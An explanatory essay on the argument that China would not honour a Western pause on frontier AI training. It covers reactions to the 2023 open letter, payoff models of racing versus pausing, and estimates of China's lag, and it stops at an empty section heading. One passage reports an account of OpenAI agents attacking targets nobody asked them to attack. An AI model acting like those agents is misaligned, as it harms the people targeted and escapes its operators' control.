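# The objection that China would not honor a Western pause on frontier AI training

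## What did the 2023 letter ask for, and who answered that China would not stop?

The China objection is an argument against halting the training of the most capable AI systems. The argument is that if developers in the United States and allied countries stop, developers in China will carry on, so the West will lose its lead and the dangerous systems will arrive anyway. In the spring of 2023, this became a standard reply to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI developers to stop such training for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from powerful technologies.

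A pause is a halt to training that lasts for a set time or until some condition is met. It would apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and would not affect most other AI work.

### How developers train a frontier model

A language model such as GPT-4, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in March 2023, is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. They start out random. During training, computers run the model on a stretch of text, compare its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the guess. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks in a stage called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to this stage, so a pause that covered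 only the initial training run would miss that improvement.

Developers measure training compute, the total computation a training run uses, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. A leading AI chip can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At that rate, one chip would need about 3,200 years for such a run, and 50,000 chips would need a little over three weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips never run at their peak for long. So a developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips that perform many multiplications at once, fast connections between them, and a data center with enough power to run them. Few organisations can put that together, which is why a pause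 on training is a conceivable policy.

### What the letter asked for

The institute published the letter on 22 March 2023. When the press covered it a week later, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023); it now has more than 31,000. Its central request was that "all AI labs" immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

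Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. Work on existing systems could continue. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and other reforms.

The letter gives no way to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4" or to verify the pause. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested training compute as a good proxy for power, so that a pause could cover runs above some threshold. It gave no figure for the threshold, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute.

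The letter does not name China. Read literally, its phrase "all key actors" covers any Chinese laboratory able to train a model beyond GPT-4, and a pause that left one out would not have been what the signatories wanted. Yet in its FAQ, the institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by arguing that six months was too short, which matters only if those countries keep training. The institute thus left room for both a unilateral pause, which the United States and its allies would undertake whatever China did, and a mutual pause, which the United States and China would each undertake on condition that the other complied.

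### The replies that invoked China

Senator Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, objected on the day the news broke. He feared that the United States would hold itself back for six months while China did not, unless the Chinese Communist Party would "show evidence that they're going to do the same thing". He also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on rival powers, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*. Jay Obernolte, a House Republican, set no such condition and said that adversaries "will certainly continue". But JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, told Fox News that he was inclined to agree with the signatories' call for caution.

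The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman tweeted that a six-month shutdown "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up". He likened it to holding up the Manhattan Project while Nazi Germany closed the gap, which he thought would have been an error. He named no country in the tweets reproduced in Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*. His claim presupposes that the United States is ahead, and whether six months would matter depends on the size of its lead.

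Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the *Australian Financial Review* on 6 April that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China". He also said in the interview that concerns about the technology "could be understated". He wanted the companies to meet and agree on guardrails while development went on (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*).

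Geoffrey Hinton's position was harder for the letter's supporters to dismiss because he regarded AI as an existential risk and had just left Google to warn about it. Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, still called a pause "utterly unrealistic", Fortune (2023) reported. He told CNN, in an interview that the Oregon station KTVZ carried, that he had not signed the letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't".

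Bill Gates is often listed with these objectors, but he claimed less than they did. *'It won't solve the challenges'* (Pringle, 2023) quotes a Reuters interview in which he said he did not understand who could stop, whether "every country in the world" would agree to stop, or why they should. The fuller Reuters text in ThePrint adds that he thought a pause would be complicated to enforce. He did not mention China or predict what it would do. He was asking how a pause would work, which was a fair question because the letter called for verification without describing any.

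The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, spoke against the pause twice in May. "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas," he told a conference in Baltimore on 3 May, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2023). Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) took the adversaries to include Russia and China. Three weeks later, in St. Louis, Sherman ruled out "taking a knee for six months" for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Demarest (2023), who covered that speech, notes that the Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects in early 2021, several of them tied to major weapons systems. GPT-4 did not yet exist then, so none of those projects could have involved training a more powerful model. Sherman was defending much more work than the letter proposed to pause.

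A Senate Armed Services subcommittee had discussed the same worry on 19 April. Rounds said that pausing "while our competitors leap ahead of us" was the greater risk, according to TechTarget. The remarks that reporters quoted did not include his condition. Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, argued that an American pause would also interrupt work on ethical standards and federal policy. But according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny recommended that companies report large computing clusters and training runs to the government. The letter's signatories had asked for much the same tracking.

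The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went furthest in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his firm a16z published in June 2023. He dismissed four of the five commonly alleged risks of AI, including the risk that it would kill people of its own accord, and accepted only that criminals and hostile governments would misuse it. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", because China's leaders see AI as a tool for controlling their population and intend to spread that model abroad. He concluded that the West should "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can". His argument for racing does not depend on anyone having proposed a pause, and it would still apply if China offered to stop, because he saw no danger in the technology itself that would make stopping worthwhile. His firm invests in AI companies, so he had a financial interest in whether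 the West raced ahead.

He also argued that a ban would require something close to world tyranny, because AI is only "math and code" and, unlike plutonium, easy to come by. That is true of the methods, but it poorly describes a frontier training run, which also needs chips.

Schmidt, Hinton and Andreessen all opposed the pause, but they disagreed about the danger and about what to do instead. Schmidt and Hinton thought the risks were grave, while Andreessen thought they were mostly imaginary. Persuading a listener that AI is dangerous therefore does not by itself answer the objection. All three were confident about how China would behave but offered no evidence for that confidence in these remarks. Chinese respondents did answer a survey question about a pause that same year.

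### Refusal, secret breach and withdrawal

"China would not stop" can mean that China will refuse to join a pause, that it will join but secretly train above the agreed threshold, or that it will join, use the time to prepare, and leave when it suits. Schmidt, Hinton, Sherman and Obernolte all predicted refusal, saying that rivals would simply carry on. Rounds and Gates had doubts about enforcement, which are closer to the prediction of secret training. None of them raised the possibility that China would join and later leave.

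A unilateral pause involves no agreement for China to honor or break, so the objection is only that China would keep training. How much ground the United States would lose depends on the length of the pause and the size of the American lead. If a rival were twelve months behind and kept up its pace, it would still be about six months behind after a six-month American pause. A rival three months behind might well be ahead by then. Nora Belrose, a researcher who argued against pausing in an online debate later in 2023, made a long-run version of this argument, that progress in the countries outside a pause sets a deadline by which the pause must end.

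Under a mutual pause, each side stops only if the other does. If China refuses, training continues in both countries and the United States has lost some diplomats' time. Even if the objection is a good reason to expect failure, it is a weak reason not to ask, and Rounds's first statement did not rule out asking.

The serious worry about a mutual pause is that China might secretly break it. American developers would pause in the belief that Chinese developers had paused too, and could lose their lead without knowing it. How serious this worry is depends on whether inspectors or intelligence agencies could detect a forbidden training run before it finished.

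Withdrawing from a pause openly does less harm than doing so secretly, because the other side is then free to resume training too. But a pause on training does not stop anyone from buying chips or improving methods. Scott Alexander, a blogger who summarised the same 2023 debate in *Pause For Thought*, calls the result a compute overhang, in which hardware accumulates during the pause and capability jumps when training resumes. A country that had planned its exit could make that jump first. The damage would depend on how much notice it had to give and how quickly American developers could restart.

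### What advocates of a pause answered

The institute gave two answers in its FAQ. One was that six months is "not long enough" for others to catch up. This defense of a unilateral pause depends on the size of the lead, and the institute gave no figure for that. The rest of the proposal also weakens this argument. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, and the institute conceded in the same FAQ that the governance reforms would "undoubtedly take longer", so the pause might have to last long enough for others to catch up.

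The other answer was that nobody "wins" by developing systems that are powerful, unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable. If that is right, a Chinese laboratory that continued would endanger China along with everyone else. But Americans would still be at risk from the Chinese system, which was Hinton's objection. The argument is therefore more useful for persuading Beijing in a negotiation than for reassuring Washington if Beijing is not listening.

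Most later advocates have instead said that they never wanted the United States to stop alone. PauseAI's *FAQ*, from a volunteer campaign group that organises protests, describes the goal as an international pause enforced by a treaty that China must also sign. On its proposal page, PauseAI accepts outright the objectors' premise that countries will not risk their competitive advantage by pausing for long if others do not. A 2026 account of the group's work, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, repeats the demand for a binding treaty.

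One route in PauseAI's plans does not need China's consent. Its *Theory of Change* lists, next to a treaty, a "unilateral supply-chain pause", on the ground that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used in training. That overlooks the chips Google designs for itself, though the number of suppliers is certainly small. "Unilateral" here means that those who control the supply chain would restrict everyone's training. This policy is closer to coercion than to restraint, so the prediction that China would decline to join is a much weaker objection to it.

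Alexander returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a bilateral agreement and an opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral pause. The supporter is willing to discuss whether China would agree, and whether it would then secretly defect, but never gets the chance. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" he finally says. As evidence, Alexander quotes PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and David Krueger, who spoke at a round of pause protests and sets out a sequence of conditional steps, first for the companies, then for the United States and China, and then for the world. All three are prominent advocates, and Alexander represents their positions accurately.

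Alexander's own earlier summary, *Pause For Thought*, describes an exception called a "surgical pause", in which the leading developer waits until dangerous AI is close and then uses its lead for safety research. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years and still arrive first. Alexander noted that a single leading laboratory could in theory do this without anyone's agreement, but that nobody may know when danger is close or how long the lead is. The letter's six-month pause had little support by then. Everyone in the 2023 debate thought AI dangerous, yet the organisers could not find anyone to argue for it. One reason Alexander gives is that if only America paused, nothing would have changed afterwards except that China would have caught up.

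No pause followed. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google in the first days, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, soon said he would not comply. Training runs kept growing. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, reported Andreessen's July 2023 remark that his conversations with policymakers in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up. In 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that developers slow down, bringing up China still changed such conversations.

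## When does doubt about China make a pause a mistake?

Written out as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the West pauses, China will keep training.
2. The West would be worse off stopping alone than racing.
3. Therefore the West should not pause.

The conclusion follows if both premises are certain. But nobody knows for certain what the Chinese government would do, and most objectors would probably accept the weaker premise that China will very likely keep training, from which the conclusion does not follow. If the chance that China continues is 70 percent, there is still a 30 percent chance that it stops. Whether the West should take that chance depends on how much better a mutual pause would be than a race, and how much worse it would be to stop alone. The politicians and executives who invoked China in 2023 mostly predicted what China would do and said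 little about those two differences, which matter just as much.

### How likely would compliance have to be?

Suppose a Western decision-maker gives each outcome a value between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). P is the value if both sides pause, R the value if both race, and L the value if only the West pauses. Let q be the chance that China complies, and assume that China races whenever the West does. Racing then yields R for sure. Pausing yields P with probability q and L otherwise, so it is the better bet when

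qP + (1 − q)L > R, or equivalently q > (R − L)/(P − L).

The top of the fraction is what the West loses by stopping alone instead of racing. The bottom is the distance between the best and the worst that a pause can bring. Three sets of beliefs give very different thresholds:

| Belief | P | R | L | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping alone is bad, but bearable | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
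| The winner gains a decisive strategic advantage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 63% |
| Racing is nearly as bad as losing | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 10% |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, which is why believing in it makes L so low. If three people hold these different beliefs but agree that China has a 30 percent chance of complying, only the one who thinks racing is nearly as bad as losing should support the pause.

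If L is at least as high as R, the threshold is zero or below, and the West should pause even if China is certain to continue. In Andreessen's view, P is no higher than R, so the threshold is at least 100 percent and no Chinese promise could justify a pause.

The meaning of q also depends on the kind of pause. For a unilateral pause, q is the chance that China stops without having promised to, which few people would consider high. For a mutual pause, q is the chance that China complies after signing, since a refusal to sign would leave the West with R. Good detection raises q by discouraging cheating and raises L by letting the West resume training sooner.

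### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The formula treats q as fixed, but Chinese leaders would face a similar choice and be just as unsure whether Washington would honor the pause. If they would rather race ahead while the United States pauses than have both countries pause, they have a reason to cheat. Otherwise, they have a reason to cheat only if they expect the Americans to.

If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if both had paused. Even a country that trusted its rival to pause would then race, so an agreement would need penalties that make cheating unattractive.

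In an assurance game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter should go after whatever he expects the other to hunt. So there are two stable outcomes, and both hunters prefer the stag. If AI is like this, a mutual pause is stable once each country is confident enough that the other will pause, but fear that the other won't can be enough to produce a race.

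*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a race is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. With these values, the formula above gives a threshold of only 10 percent, which is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could hold even if inspectors missed a lot. But the threshold is this low because they think racing is almost as bad as losing, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks a race would go well.

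Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether a country gains by racing against a rival that has stopped. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out the condition in a model for RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one-half.

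Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. With the made-up values A = 1, B = 0.2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.24, so neither country wants to cheat once both put the shared cost above 0.24. Substituting these payoffs into the formula for q gives a threshold of exactly 50 percent at the border between the two games, with lower thresholds in the stag hunt and higher ones in the prisoner's dilemma.

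In every version of this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. That result depends on assuming that one reckless country does as much damage as two. Racing then adds no danger once the rival is racing, so L can never reach R. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption as one that later work could change.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a simpler test. In it, a country that builds superintelligence while its rival pauses will either control it and win, or lose control and cause doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building does more expected harm than good once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. That threshold falls to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50 percent if doom is only as bad as winning is good.

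The essay responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but Ash wrote that if superintelligence is dangerous, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that kept its promise to pause could not retaliate after its rival had secretly built a working system. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. The essay replies that a country racing against a paused rival has no fear of losing, so that fear cannot be what tempts it to cheat.

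That is right about the temptation to cheat, but Ash's point still affects how much trust a pause needs. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to a rival is only as bad as winning is good, the essay's payoffs favor a pause when the chance that China honors it is above 31 percent. If losing is as bad as doom, that threshold rises to 44 percent. A reader of the essay also objected that leaders may value winning far more than it allows, since superintelligence might keep them from dying of old age.

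In all these models, the outcome depends on what each government believes. If Washington thinks the chance of doom is 20 percent and Beijing thinks it is 1 percent, the United States may be in a stag hunt while China is in a prisoner's dilemma. American fear of AI would then do nothing to make China comply.

An agreement would also probably hold better if the two governments made it early. When a prisoner's dilemma repeats with no known end, each side can deter cheating by threatening to race again. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat is weaker when AGI could arrive in any round, because its arrival ends the game before anyone can punish the cheat. Cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study,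 finds that existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

### How a race makes developers less careful

The value of R depends on how dangerous a race would be, and part of that danger comes from the racing itself. Much of the later work extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

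A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table below uses the paper's formulas to give the chance of disaster when each team chooses its best reply to the others. It assumes maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, which means that capability can matter up to twice as much as cutting corners on safety.

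| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

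It is usually dangerous, too, for teams to know how far along their rivals are. When every team knows this, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions, while one with a rival just behind cuts them to stay in front. This complicates arms control, because inspections that build trust may also reveal who is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

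Their model has no option to pause, but it shows how stopping alone could be the better choice. If there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and e and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is two-thirds and each team's expected value is only 0.25. If one team withdrew, the other would have no reason to hurry and could choose full safety, which would give the team that withdrew 0.5. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the team that withdrew would get nothing, so withdrawing could never leave it better off. The example also assumes that a single careful rival remains, but several Chinese developers compete with one another, and an American pause would not end that competition.

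Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a choice between racing and pausing, and distinguish a country that leads from one that lags. They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For some values in the model, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome they call Subversion. Objectors predict that China would race in this way, but the leader in this outcome still does better by pausing than by racing.

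Suppose the leading country has an 88 percent chance of winning if both race, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. By their formulas, the leader should pause even if its rival keeps racing once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard keeps racing until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. If the two countries are level, neither should pause alone until catastrophe is almost nine times as bad.

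The leader can do this mainly because pausing does not take it out of the race. It still has a 62 percent chance of getting there first and safely. The pause in this model is thus closer to a careful slowdown than to giving up the technology, so the result provides little evidence about a long halt. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

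### How bad would it be to stop alone?

People who think L is very low usually fear that China would dominate the West, that it would build AI carelessly, or both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expresses both fears, even though he wants AI development to slow down. He writes that Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing" and that, even if they avoided those risks, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military point more strongly in 2024, writing that countries that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

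Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring such dominance, and argue that this would make a race dangerous. Dominating a nuclear power would require the ability to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, so China would see an American project nearing success as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was complete. China would hold back if it did not understand the threat, but then it would not be racing either. It might also hold back if the project were secret, which is unlikely at that scale. Finally, it might hold back if it expected to win, but then the United States would have no comfortable lead to use for safety work.

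They add that only a very rapid jump in capability would give one country such an advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Developers would also find it hardest to keep control during a rapid jump. The few people who controlled the system would gain the same power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

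If they are right, belief in decisive strategic advantage lowers R as well as L. With L at 0.1 and R still at 0.6, the West needs a 63 percent chance of Chinese compliance to justify a pause. If the belief also lowers R to 0.3, the threshold falls to 25 percent, below the 40 percent in the starting case. The belief makes a pause harder to justify only if R stays above about 0.42. People who cite decisive advantage as a reason to race therefore need to explain why the race would go tolerably well.

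A government that cares above all about its own survival may build superintelligence even if it knows that doing so is dangerous. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. An agreement would reverse their choice if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

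The other claim about L is that an uncontrolled system would harm everyone, whoever built it. This danger exists both in a race and when China continues alone, so it narrows the gap between R and L. If superintelligence has an even chance of destroying everything of value in either case, R halves to 0.3, L halves to 0.2, and the threshold falls from 40 percent to 14 percent.

Amodei would answer that the danger depends on who builds the AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If only Chinese carelessness created the danger, L would fall to 0.2 while R stayed near 0.6, and the West would need a 57 percent chance that China would comply to justify a pause.

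This is the best answer to the claim that everyone would lose together, but it needs evidence that American developers are much more careful. Amodei's account of 2026 in his September essay gives some reason to doubt that they are. He describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that American developers have not been careful enough, which is largely why he wants to slow down, though they don't show that Chinese developers are equally careful.

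Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the military claim instead. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions what a lead in AI would be a lead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots or uses AI in more of its factories. AI-driven drones also need minerals, components, factories and trained units, which a better model does not supply by itself. A lead that lasts only a month, until the next release, may change nothing on a battlefield. If he is right, L is much closer to R than talk of domination suggests.

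Amodei had replied to this kind of doubt in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. He compared very powerful AI to a country of ten million people, all Nobel-level experts in every field, and asked what that would do to national power. Such a workforce could presumably design the drones and improve the factories too. The comparison is persuasive if AI becomes that capable, though physical production would still take time. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control a system powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength.

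The objection is strongest if AI is powerful enough to let one country dominate its rivals but a careful developer can still control it. A Chinese lead would then be a real danger that an American lead could prevent. If AI is too weak to overcome differences in industry and armed forces, stopping alone does less harm. If it is too powerful for any developer to control, winning the race is little better than losing it. The case for racing assumes that AI will stay between these extremes for long enough to matter.

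Anthropic, Amodei's company, seems to assume something like this. It argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused the company of taking such beliefs on faith. The criticism is fair where the company says what a Chinese lead would cause without explaining how, but the lack of an explanation does not make those consequences unlikely. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policies that follow from its view.

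Critics of racing also point out that an American lead could provoke a conflict. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. This danger lowers R more than L, since an American pause would give Beijing less reason to strike early.

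A country can also harm itself by racing. In 2023, a Microsoft executive told Vox that Chinese institutions would not slow down just because Americans did. Robert Wright answered in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* that America could also lose by failing to prepare. He thought a Chinese conquest very unlikely, but found it quite plausible that political bots and rapid job losses would throw American society into chaos while China, slightly behind, stayed stable.

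His argument is a better case for regulating the use of AI than for halting training. The bots and agents that worried him ran on existing models, and the 2023 letter would have let work on those continue. A pause would still have delayed the stronger models that followed and given institutions more time to adapt. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes the related argument that resilience and risk management should be core parts of national AI competition.

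Better defenses could also make it less harmful to stop alone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI development takes. The paper does not propose a pause, but a country that could withstand a rival's better AI would have a higher L, and would need less confidence in Chinese compliance before it stopped. A large enough lead in AI would have a similar effect for a short pause.

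## How far behind the United States is China in frontier AI?

Jeffrey Ding, Jenny Xiao and Helen Toner, three researchers who followed Chinese AI closely, argued in June 2023 that Americans were overestimating it. They wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that Chinese language models trailed American ones and that Chinese developers depended heavily on foreign research and technology. They concluded that regulating AI would not cost the United States its lead. If they were right, the replies to the open letter overstated the danger, because a country that is far behind and relies on foreign research is unlikely to take the lead in six months.

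DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, made that view harder to hold. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month after R1, took about 3.5 × 10^26, nearly ninety times as much. Yet R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index of general capability, and Grok 3 scored 138.7. Stanford University's annual AI Index also found that R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Business Today (2026).

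R1 still followed an American idea. OpenAI had released the first of these "reasoning" models four months earlier, and its o1 model of December 2024 scored 142.7 in Epoch AI's data. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think more highly of two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. So part of the 2023 argument still held after DeepSeek released R1. Chinese developers were still following American ones, but within months and with a small fraction of the computing power.

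### How many months?

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests, called benchmarks, and finding when an American model first reached that score. Epoch AI's index uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones, then gives each AI model the score that best predicts its results. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

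The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce, found a slightly larger gap in the spring of 2026. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so each additional point of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, came out about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so its odds were about twelve times as good.

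By contrast, Stanford's researchers wrote that April that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, as Business Today reports. But a small difference in scores can mean a long delay. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 got 90 percent right in CAISI's tests and GPT-5.5 got 96 percent. Stanford's other figures show a wider gap. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the United States had 50 notable models to China's 30, and $285.9 billion in private AI investment.

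In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Until then, American companies and policymakers had taken comfort in an estimated lead of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called "China has caught up in frontier AI".

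The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) concluded in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that they had not. The Chinese model K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, but it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, based on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October. Like K3, it is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. By this method, R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95, and K3.1 Pro was 64 when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. By 3 December,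 the figure for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). The company did not release the model's parameters, so comparisons such as Raschka's, which cover open-weight models, do not include it. Alibaba's claim is weak evidence of how the model compares with American ones.

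| Source | Models | Lag | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch's index |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Public and private benchmarks in five fields |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Epoch's index |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
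| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

### Why the estimates disagree

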